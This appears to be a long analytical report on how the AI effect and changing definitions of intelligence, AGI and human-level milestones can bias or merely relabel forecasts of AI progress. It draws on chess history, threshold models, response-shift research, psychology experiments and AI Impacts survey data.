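# How changing definitions of intelligence affect forecasts of AI progress

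## What an AI milestone forecast is, and how its definition can change

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction of when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will first reach a stated achievement, or milestone, such as beating the world chess champion, winning a medal in a mathematics contest or doing every job that people do. Surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and individual experts all produce these forecasts. Some milestones, such as beating the chess champion, leave little to argue about. Others are defined using words like "intelligence" or "human-level", and people change what they mean by those words, often just after a machine has done something new. The tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it is known as the AI effect.

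If the standards for a milestone change but its name doesn't, forecasts could be wrong in a consistent direction. The standards might also change only in the commentary, without affecting the forecasts. Chess is a good first example because the predictions, the result and the commentary are all on record.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the first paper on the subject. He thought chess was an ideal problem to start with because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too hard to solve, and its discrete structure suits a digital computer. He noted that people generally believed skilful play required thinking, so a solution would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to "further restrict" their concept of thinking. The second option is now called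 the AI effect, and Shannon described it 47 years before a machine beat the world champion in a match.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter posed ten questions about AI near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds and formal systems, and gave answers that he labelled speculations. One question was "Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone?" He answered no. "There may be programs which can beat anyone at chess," he wrote, "but they will not be exclusively chess players." He expected them to be "programs of general intelligence" that would be "just as temperamental as people" and might turn down a game because they would rather discuss poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step back from a task and view it from outside, and that a program with enough of this ability to beat everyone would not stay confined to chess.

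IBM's Deep Blue had no such ability. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), the computer scientist Richard Korf describes its main method, which dates from the 1950s. The program generates its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a rough formula. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option, and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

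Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after that first game. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He concluded that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker. He now ranked music and literature above chess.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Hofstadter's 1979 prediction "thoroughly disproved by the event". Deep Blue could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the value of being able to abstract. As proof, he cited Kasparov's win in 1996, when the champion stepped outside the game, found the program's weakness and exploited it. Kasparov lost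 the rematch about a year later. Davis had already added that his essential point would survive a defeat, which may well be true, but it also means that no chess result could have counted against it. He was still right to separate the forecast, which was false, from the question of whether abstraction matters to intelligence.

Hofstadter's later remarks about Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov varied. In autumn 1997, after the match, he organised public symposia on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* lists chess and go first among the areas where he had found programs with strikingly human-like results. In 2007 he conceded that he would not have predicted that such a "boring" program design would beat the champion. By 2013 he was dismissive. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*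 quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Then in 2023, in the interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he listed Deep Blue's win first in a series of "unreachable goals" that computers had reached, and described his core beliefs as collapsing. He gave the same event less weight for years and then more, which shows that the AI effect can reverse.

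Hofstadter was not alone in making the first of those moves. The magazine American Heritage judged that most people eventually thought the match had shown that calculation was enough for chess. This is the magazine's impression and isn't based on a poll, but it fits the rest of the record.

### Two things that people redefine

The best-known description of the AI effect comes from Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field who wrote *Machines Who Think*. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) quotes her as writing that "every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something", a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking". Her examples were playing good checkers and solving simple, relatively informal problems. In a short piece for the website Edge, McCorduck attributed the problem to "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking. She also believed the dispute had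 died out after the 1980s, because machines that think had become part of ordinary life.

The other standard formulation is Tesler's theorem, best known as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Larry Tesler corrects this in his *CV*, writing that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

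The misquotation changes the subject from intelligence to the label "AI", and people do redefine both. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, was complaining about the label when he said, in the version quoted in Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Korf's paper is about the label too. IBM's web pages for the Kasparov matches said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. As far as Korf could tell, the company was equating AI with the simulation of human thought. He suspected a commercial motive, since the matches were marketing and "AI" had become an embarrassing term after years of broken promises. He saw successful areas of research separate from AI too. Expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), computer vision and speech understanding had all begun as AI and then set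 up their own conferences and journals. If successful areas keep leaving, only failed and untested work is still called AI. IBM has since changed its answer. Its history page, *Deep Blue*, credits the machine's play to brute force but still presents the match as a herald of artificial intelligence.

A change of label does little harm to a forecast. Anyone who predicted the year a computer would beat the world chess champion could check the result whether or not IBM called the computer AI. A change in what counts as intelligence is more serious, because many forecast questions use the word "intelligence" or a related term.

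### The parts of a forecast

Take the question "When will a computer beat the world chess champion?" A forecast that answers it has five parts:

- the concept, meaning the thing people actually care about, which for Shannon's contemporaries was thinking and for others just chess skill;
- the test that stands for the concept, here games against the reigning champion (the usual word for choosing such a test is operationalisation);
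- the threshold, meaning how well the machine must do on the test;
- the judge, meaning whoever rules on whether the machine has done it;
- the date.

Forecasting websites publish resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether and when an event has happened. These rules specify the test, the threshold and the judge, while the concept often appears only in the title. The forecaster predicts the date and should revise it in response to new evidence. Any of the concept, test, threshold or judge can also change while the title stays the same.

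People who ask "When will artificial general intelligence arrive?" can mean different things by the term. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) traces "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997 and explains it as a system that can understand, learn and act across many domains as flexibly as a human mind. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that learned anything an average person can learn, about as well as that person, would meet the first definition but not the second, which requires outperforming people. A large collection of specialised systems might meet the second but not the first. "AGI by 2030" is therefore not a forecast until it specifies a definition. Without one, some people could declare in 2026 that AGI had arrived while others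 looked at the same systems and denied it.

Tests also get replaced. For decades the standard test of humanlike intelligence was the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a person exchanges text with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025 and that this "barely made the news". By then, people who asked when AI would become humanlike had other tests in mind, such as doctoral-level mathematics or prize-winning fiction.

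The date of the chess milestone also depends on the threshold. A computer beat the world champion in a single game in February 1996 and in a match in May 1997. If the computer has to take the title, the 1997 match did not count. As the psychologist Christopher Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World*, Kasparov was still world champion afterwards because the title was not at stake. Hofstadter's phrase, a program that can "beat anyone", sets a stricter threshold than a narrow win over one man in six games.

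Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology depended in part on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which was for OpenAI to declare. On 28 October 2025 the two companies revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The revision changed who judges whether AGI has been reached but left the definition in OpenAI's charter as it was. The terms "outperform", "most" and "economically valuable" in that definition all leave room for judgement, and a panel may well read them differently from a company with a financial interest in the answer.

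### Tightening, loosening and the median

Tightening is a change of definition that makes a milestone harder to reach, and loosening is a change that makes it easier. Tightening pushes the forecast date later and loosening pulls it earlier. The logic is simple when one definition contains the other. Suppose that every machine which meets the strict version also meets the lenient one. Let *T* be the date on which a machine first meets the lenient version and *T*′ the date for the strict one. Then *T*′ can't come before *T*, and for any year *t*

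P(*T*′ ≤ *t*) ≤ P(*T* ≤ *t*).

A consistent forecaster must give the strict version of a milestone a date at least as late as the looser version's. The gap varies by case. In chess, going from winning one game to winning a match took fifteen months.

This applies to a forecaster who knows about the change. If the definition tightens after the forecast is made, the milestone will be met later, so a forecast that was right about the original milestone will look too early. It will look too late if the definition loosens.

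Many redefinitions are neither stricter nor looser than the definition they replace. When Hofstadter moved music and literature above chess, he swapped one test for another, and a machine could pass either while failing the other. Whether such a swap makes the milestone come earlier or later depends on which test machines pass first, which nobody knows for certain beforehand.

Most published forecasts are given as a median, which can mean two things. For a group, the median is the middle forecast when the members' forecasts are put in order. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the group's median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if the last person had said 2500. For one forecaster, the median is the year by which that person thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Someone with a median of 2040 may still see a one-in-five chance that it happens by 2030.

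This report often refers to two milestones from surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, or FAOL, means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Survey respondents put FAOL far later than HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Both are stricter than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because they cover every task or occupation rather than most work, so a forecaster who gave HLMI an earlier date than OpenAI's AGI would be contradicting themselves.

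### Biased forecasts, or only changed talk

The chess forecasts were wrong in both directions. Korf recalls that from about 1960 on, people in the field claimed almost continuously that a computer would defeat the world champion within ten years. This happened in 1997, so the claim was 27 years too early when made in 1960 and correct only from 1987 onwards. Hofstadter gave no year but erred in the other direction, because he expected a champion program to have general intelligence, which he then thought so remote that it did not worry him.

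Redefinition caused neither error. The optimists' milestone was the same in 1997 as in 1960, but they underestimated the work needed to reach it. Hofstadter was wrong in 1979 about the link between chess and intelligence, and he didn't revise his view of chess until 1996, so the revision can't explain his mistake. In this case the AI effect changed what people said about the result, but not how any forecast scored.

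A forecast of "humanlike intelligence" lacks that protection. Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article opens with a friend's claim that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, perhaps superhuman. If the friend is right, someone who predicted in 1995 that humanlike AI would exist by 2025 was correct by 1995 standards but may be marked wrong by 2025 standards. The friend's claim is a guess, since nobody can go back and ask people in 1995. Researchers can, however, check whether forecasts with loosely defined milestones have drifted in ways that forecasts with fixed ones have not. If they have, redefinition may have biased the forecasts themselves; otherwise, it has probably changed only how people talk about results.

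## Theory: how redefinition would bias a forecast, and how to tell it from learning

When a group's forecast for a milestone moves from 2040 to 2035, its members may have learned something about AI. They may also have changed what they mean by the milestone, or different people may have answered. A simple model separates these three explanations.

### A forecast with a moving threshold

Suppose that a single index measures AI capability and that a milestone arrives when the index reaches a threshold. Let *C* be the index in survey year *t*, *g* the yearly growth that respondents expect, and *H* the threshold. The forecast date is

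*D* = *t* + (*H* − *C*) / *g*.

In 2022 the index is at 50, grows by 10 a year and must reach 100, so respondents forecast 2027. By 2024 it is at 80 and grows by 15 a year. Their new forecast depends on whether they still require 100 or now require 120.

| Survey | Index | Growth per year | Threshold | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 2027.0 |
| 2024, old threshold | 80 | 15 | 100 | 2025.3 |
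| 2024, raised threshold | 80 | 15 | 120 | 2026.7 |

The new evidence alone brings the date forward by 20 months, but the higher threshold pushes it back by 16, so the published date is only four months earlier. With a threshold of 125, the date would not have moved, and a reader might have concluded that the respondents had learned nothing from two years of fast progress.

How much of the change in a forecast is attributed to evidence and how much to the threshold depends on which is calculated first. If we raise the threshold first, at the 2022 growth rate, the date moves from 2027 to 2029, and the evidence then brings it forward by 28 months. The total change is the same, but the threshold now accounts for 24 months instead of 16, because the 20 extra points take longer at slower growth. Anyone who claims that redefinition added a certain number of months to a forecast should therefore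 say which growth rate they assumed.

Redefinition also distorts how forecasts are scored. If growth stays at 15 a year, the index reaches 100 in spring 2025, and the date forecast in 2022 was 20 months too late. A judge who applies the threshold of 120 would find it only four months too late. Tightening the definition therefore makes forecasters who underestimated progress look more accurate.

A change in who answers can outweigh both effects. Suppose newcomers join in 2024 who also require 120 but expect growth of only 10 a year, and so forecast 2028. If they outnumber the returning respondents, the group's median becomes 2028, a year later than the 2022 median, even though everyone who answered twice moved to an earlier date. The change in a published date is therefore the sum of the effects of evidence, the moved threshold and the changed membership. A researcher can remove the membership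 effect only by using people who answered in both rounds.

### Learning where the threshold lies

Real forecasters seldom know the threshold exactly, so they can revise it without redefining anything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its main index was the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

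AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028. He now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. That is perhaps a third of the whole move, but this is a rough estimate because the group's model also allows the doublings to speed up.

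Kokotajlo lowered *H* without loosening the milestone. The milestone is defined by what a company would choose to do, and he revised his estimate of the time horizon at which a company would make that choice. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added other indices and came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift is now 2, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and the milestone needs an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

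They could swap indices because the milestone's definition does not mention any. "Human-level intelligence" has no such fixed definition. If someone now demands a higher score before calling a system intelligent, they may have learned that the old score was a poor guide, or they may now mean something more demanding by "intelligent". An outsider who sees only the new forecast date can't tell which.

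### Real change, recalibration and reconception

Researchers who compare questionnaires from before and after an event have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change in 1976. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines the three clearly. In gamma change, people change their concept of what they are rating. After a training course, for example, they may understand "peer leadership" differently. In beta change, they keep the concept but recalibrate the scale, so behaviour they rated 2 before the course gets a 3 afterwards. Alpha change is real change in the thing itself, and researchers should infer it only after ruling out gamma and then beta change.

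All three could occur in AI surveys. In alpha change, a respondent might bring a date forward because models have improved faster than expected. In beta change, a respondent who once took "human-level" to mean a typical adult might now take it to mean a leading expert. In gamma change, a respondent who used to think of intelligence as solving hard problems might now think of it as learning new skills from a few examples. In the threshold model, alpha change alters *C* and *g*, beta change alters *H*, and gamma change replaces the index. After gamma change, subtracting one date from another makes little sense because the dates refer to different events.

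Psychologists call much the same thing "response shift". Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979, after participants in a programme meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic at the end, even though interviews suggested that it had helped. The researchers' explanation was that the participants' standards had changed. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines response shift as any observed change not fully explained by change in what is being measured. It describes a patient who rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the agony of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain 3. Someone who has used a 2026 AI system may likewise rate a 2023 system lower than they once did.

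Several of the methods for detecting these shifts would work in AI surveys:

- In a "then-test", people rate their earlier state again from where they stand now. AI researchers could say in 2026 how close the best system of 2023 was to human level, and a surveyor could compare this with what the same researchers said in 2023. Memory is a weakness here. As Vanier and colleagues note, people who expect to have improved tend to recall a worse starting point than they really had.
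- With vignettes, people rate the same written description on each occasion. A surveyor could describe what an imaginary AI system can and can't do, in identical words every time, and any change in the ratings could not come from progress in AI. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that ratings may drift for irrelevant reasons if the description lies outside people's experience, as a description of future AI would.
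- Bedeian and colleagues ask people to rate both actual and ideal conditions. Improvement in actual conditions should leave the ideal ratings alone, so they regress each person's later ideal ratings on the earlier ones. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that the scale has stayed put. Otherwise the fitted line converts old ratings to the new scale. For AI, the equivalent of the ideal is the score on a fixed test that a respondent would accept as human-level.

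In medicine these shifts are common but mostly small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected some response shift. But those studies tested 4,868 effects, and only 793 of them showed one. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the medians for changed priorities or concepts rarely exceeded 0.15. AI researchers may well differ from patients, since some have public positions to defend, but the review is a reason to expect that redefinition will more often change forecasts slightly than overturn them. Redefinition may also be hard to sort into types, since *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that people who reconceived their quality of life commonly changed their priorities too.

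### When redefinition is justified

People who drop a test after a machine passes it often have a reason. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023, defends them on the ground that "only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People adopted the test because, among humans, passing it goes with some wider ability.
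2. A machine has passed the test.
3. The machine lacks the wider ability.
4. So passing the test does not show the wider ability, and people should stop treating it as if it did.

The blog's example is the Advanced Placement biology exam, taken by American high school students. The blog suggests that five years before GPT-4 got a top mark, almost anyone would have said that doing so required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 apparently did it by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge.

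The argument is valid, but its weak point is the claim that the machine lacks the wider ability. That claim needs evidence from outside the test, such as GPT-4 failing a task that anyone who can reason about biology could do. A critic who points only to the mechanism ("it just predicts the next word") assumes that such a mechanism can't produce reasoning, which is the point in dispute.

Second Thoughts treats driverless cars as a parallel case, but the goal there was always a car that copes with whatever human drivers cope with. Sixteen years after a promising 2007 contest, companies were still discovering obstacles. People disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete. Engineers had learned that the goal was further away than they thought. This is the same kind of revision as Kokotajlo's, but in the opposite direction, and it can make a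 forecast wrong without anyone redefining anything.

The usual reply to the defence is that it would excuse any retreat, because no result can count against critics who may discover after every success that the test was incomplete. Redefinition is therefore legitimate only if the critics can name the missing ability and say how to test for it before a machine passes the new test. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, makes this point in terms taken from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding epicycles, small extra circles, to fit planetary motions they had already observed. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers who believed Newton calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Both groups changed their account to save a theory, but only the Newtonians made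 a new prediction that could have turned out to be false.

ARC-AGI is a hard case for both sides. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to measure it. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, the best systems then scored about 5%, and people came close to full marks. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version followed in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human scores on it. A third, interactive version came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it that spring. The essay argues that none of this moves the goalposts, because each version comes with a specific account of the abilities that systems still lack. For the third version, these are exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

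Chollet meets the requirement to name the missing ability in advance, at least looking forward. His definition has not changed since 2019, and each new test was available before machines did well on it. The case is weaker looking back. If the original puzzles measured how efficiently a system acquires skills, o3's score was evidence that it had some of that ability. Low scores on later puzzles don't cancel that evidence, since they may show only that the new puzzles are harder. A prediction closer to the Neptune example would be about the world outside the puzzles, for instance that a system scoring near zero on the third version will also struggle to pick up unfamiliar work. A partial check in the spring of 2026 was not encouraging. AI Futures Project found that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" while scores on the third version were still near zero. A defender could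 fairly answer that coding is familiar work for these models. The revision therefore looks honest, but its claim about what the models lack needs more testing.

However we judge Chollet, a forecast should be scored on the test it was about. Someone who predicted in 2019 when AI would match people on ARC-AGI was predicting a result on the puzzles that existed then. Even a good reason for introducing a new test only justifies asking a new question, and never justifies scoring old forecasts by the new standard.

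### Why vagueness matters more as the target nears

For years, leaving "AGI" vague did little harm to forecasts because AGI seemed far away. In the worked example's 2024 survey, a threshold of 100 is 1.3 years away and one of 120 is 2.7 years away, so choosing the higher threshold roughly doubles the wait. Thresholds of 1,000 and 1,020 are also 20 points apart, but they are about 61 and 63 years away, and no forecaster is accurate enough at that range for the difference to matter.

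The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI, and the term was useful for distinguishing the idea from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. By 2026, Toner argues, the best systems met some people's definitions and fell well short of others'. Uneven progress makes the problem worse. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Because it is far better at some things than at others, it may meet them years apart. In the model's terms, each definition follows its own index.

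AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) goes further, arguing that AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects. If so, no visible event will settle whether AI has crossed the threshold, which makes AGI a poor warning signal. But a threshold can be exact even if it is arbitrary. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra started from a vague idea, software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and then defined that impact as growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. People can dispute her choice of threshold, but economists could tell whether the world had crossed it.

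### A run of changes in one direction

If a forecast keeps moving the same way, it is tempting to infer bias, on the grounds that a rational forecaster would have seen the trend and jumped to the end of it. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, shows why this is a mistake. A rational forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold tomorrow. It need not be as likely to rise as to fall. Suppose that someone gives an event a 60% chance and expects the next piece of news to move this up to 63% or down to 54%. The average comes out right if the rise is twice as likely as the fall:

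⅔ × 63% + ⅓ × 54% = 60%.

This person will usually move up, can say so beforehand, and has made no error.

Dates drift even more readily, because the rule applies to probabilities and not to median years. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about thirteen and a half years away, so every year without the event pushes that date back by a year. This alone could produce something like Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of AI always seem to lie about thirty years ahead. Meanwhile, if the event still hasn't happened, the chance that it happens by the end of 2030 falls from 64% at the start of 2011 to 40% at the start of 2021.

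Lewis recommends checking calibration instead, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. This takes many resolved questions, and AI surveys provide fewer than they seem to, because thirty milestones that all move earlier after one burst of progress are closer to one observation than to thirty.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer another check. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example above, expected movement is ⅔ × 0.03² + ⅓ × 0.06² = 0.0018, and uncertainty falls on average by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.2382. If a forecaster instead goes from 60% to 40% because the definition tightens, and back to 60% because it loosens,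 movement is 0.08 but uncertainty has not fallen. Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty is therefore a warning sign of redefinition, although overreaction to news would also produce it.

Forecasts with fixed milestones do not always move in the same direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports a drop within a year from about 25% to about 15% in the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the start of 2029. The milestone stayed the same while the evidence changed. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved the other way in 2026.

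### What each explanation predicts

AI forecasts could be wrong because people redefine milestones, because respondents know too little and are guessing, or because they know the field but still underestimate its speed. Each explanation leads to different predictions. In the table, redefinition is taken to mean making milestones harder to meet, as the AI effect implies; making them easier would reverse the signs.

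| Evidence | Redefinition | Ignorance | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a number on a named measure | No consistent error | Large errors in both directions | Results run ahead of forecasts |
| Vague milestones compared with exact ones | Vague dates come forward less, or recede | Wide disagreement about both | Both come forward after surprises |
| One person rating the same description of a system, years apart | Rating falls once machines pass related tests | Rating varies without a pattern | Rating stays about the same |
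| Two wordings with the same meaning | Similar dates | Very different dates | Similar dates |
| Something AI has already done | "That doesn't count" | A future date, from people who haven't heard | Recognised as done |

The clearest recent example of underestimation involves a speed-up, whose meaning did not change, rather than a milestone. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. This is only one miss, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But these forecasters already expected unusually fast progress, so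 excessive caution about AI is an unlikely explanation.

The three causes can operate together and cancel out. Respondents who underestimate progress and then tighten the milestone may publish the same date for years and look well calibrated, so past forecasts for a vague milestone are weak evidence about redefinition. A better measure is the difference between how far the same respondents move their dates for vague milestones and for exact ones over the same period. This measure is still flawed because vague milestones also tend to be broader and harder. A new model that nearly settles a forecast about a mathematics contest may provide little evidence about general intelligence. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different descriptions of the same achievement.

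## Experiments on wording and on shifting standards

Surveys of AI researchers have included experiments on question wording since 2016. The organisers ran them to check their survey questions, not to study the AI effect, but the results show how much a definition can change a forecast. Psychologists have tested whether standards shift at all, using ordinary participants rather than AI researchers.

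### Whether standards move

People widen a category when examples of it become rare, as Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In one task, participants saw dots one at a time, in shades from blue to purple, and called each one blue or purple. Once blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. They did this even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it.

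This could produce the AI effect without anyone deciding to raise a standard. As obvious blunders by chatbots become rare, users may start to count smaller slips as blunders, making "doesn't make stupid mistakes" a harder standard to meet. Knowing about the AI effect might not protect a forecaster from it, since warnings did not protect Levari's participants.

But rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search images for a target that seldom appears become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this well-established finding with the blue-dot result. If people look for AI failures the same way, they will overlook a larger share of them as failures become rare, and the standard will loosen. The experiments don't show which task is more like judging an AI system. The blue-dot result would also benefit from more checking. FORRT's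 *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on an open-science website, nominates it for replication with new data, although the nominator already considers it robust.

A more direct test uses news about AI. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those that people think only humans have, such as personality and beliefs. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people took part in the main test. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes, such as personality,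 morality and relationships.

Because participants were randomly assigned an article, the difference in ratings is good evidence that news about AI changes what people emphasise. It is weaker evidence about forecasts. Participants gave their ratings just after reading one article, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually get used to AI advances and stop adjusting. They also measured ideas of human nature, not of intelligence. Someone could decide that morality is essential to being human and still give the same date for HLMI, which is defined only by tasks, quality and cost.

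In the experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attributed a humanlike mind to artificial agents with social and emotional abilities, and this led them to judge real people as less human. When the agents had abilities that humans could not have, people instead contrasted humans with the agents. If the lower view of humans carried over to forecasting, "human-level" would become an easier standard, which is the opposite of what the AI effect implies.

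Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed identical slogans for a public health campaign to nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. They told some participants that an AI system had written the slogans and others that a human professional had. Participants found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI. Because only the stated author differed, the experiment shows clearly that the label matters, but it measured how meaningful people found a task, not how much intelligence they thought the slogans showed.

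None of these participants forecast anything. They rated dots, faces, traits and slogans, whereas an AI researcher estimates when AI will meet a written definition and knows the subject far better. These experiments make it plausible that standards drift, but they don't measure how many years the drift would add to a forecast or take off it. Measuring that would require experiments on forecasters themselves.

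### One milestone, two wordings

The research project AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Respondents randomly receive a question about either HLMI or FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two. The dates below are the years in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%.

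| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thought it was 24 years away, while the 774 who answered about full automation of labor (FAOL) thought it was 93 years away. The 2025 paper gives the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 instead of 2138, but this difference is small compared with the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

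The gap is large, and the dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should not come later than HLMI. If anything, the FAOL wording is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so the contradiction appears only when we treat the answers as the opinion of a single body of experts.

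The gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appears among researchers who otherwise disagree. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 169 years away. Asking a different group of experts can affect forecasts much less than changing the question. Toby Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to AI experts and roboticists in 2017 and got medians of 2061 and 2065. The median for the machine-learning researchers in Grace's survey, calculated the same way, was 2057.

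Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what causes the gap. The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions, so several explanations are possible.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But they would have to be remarkably pessimistic for this to explain the whole difference. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Respondents asked for probabilities gave HLMI, on average, an 18.3% chance of arriving within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. To produce that gap alone, disruption would need about a two-in-three chance, in their view, of blocking such progress within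 a decade. The twenty-year averages, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply roughly the same chance of disruption, although that risk ought to grow with time.

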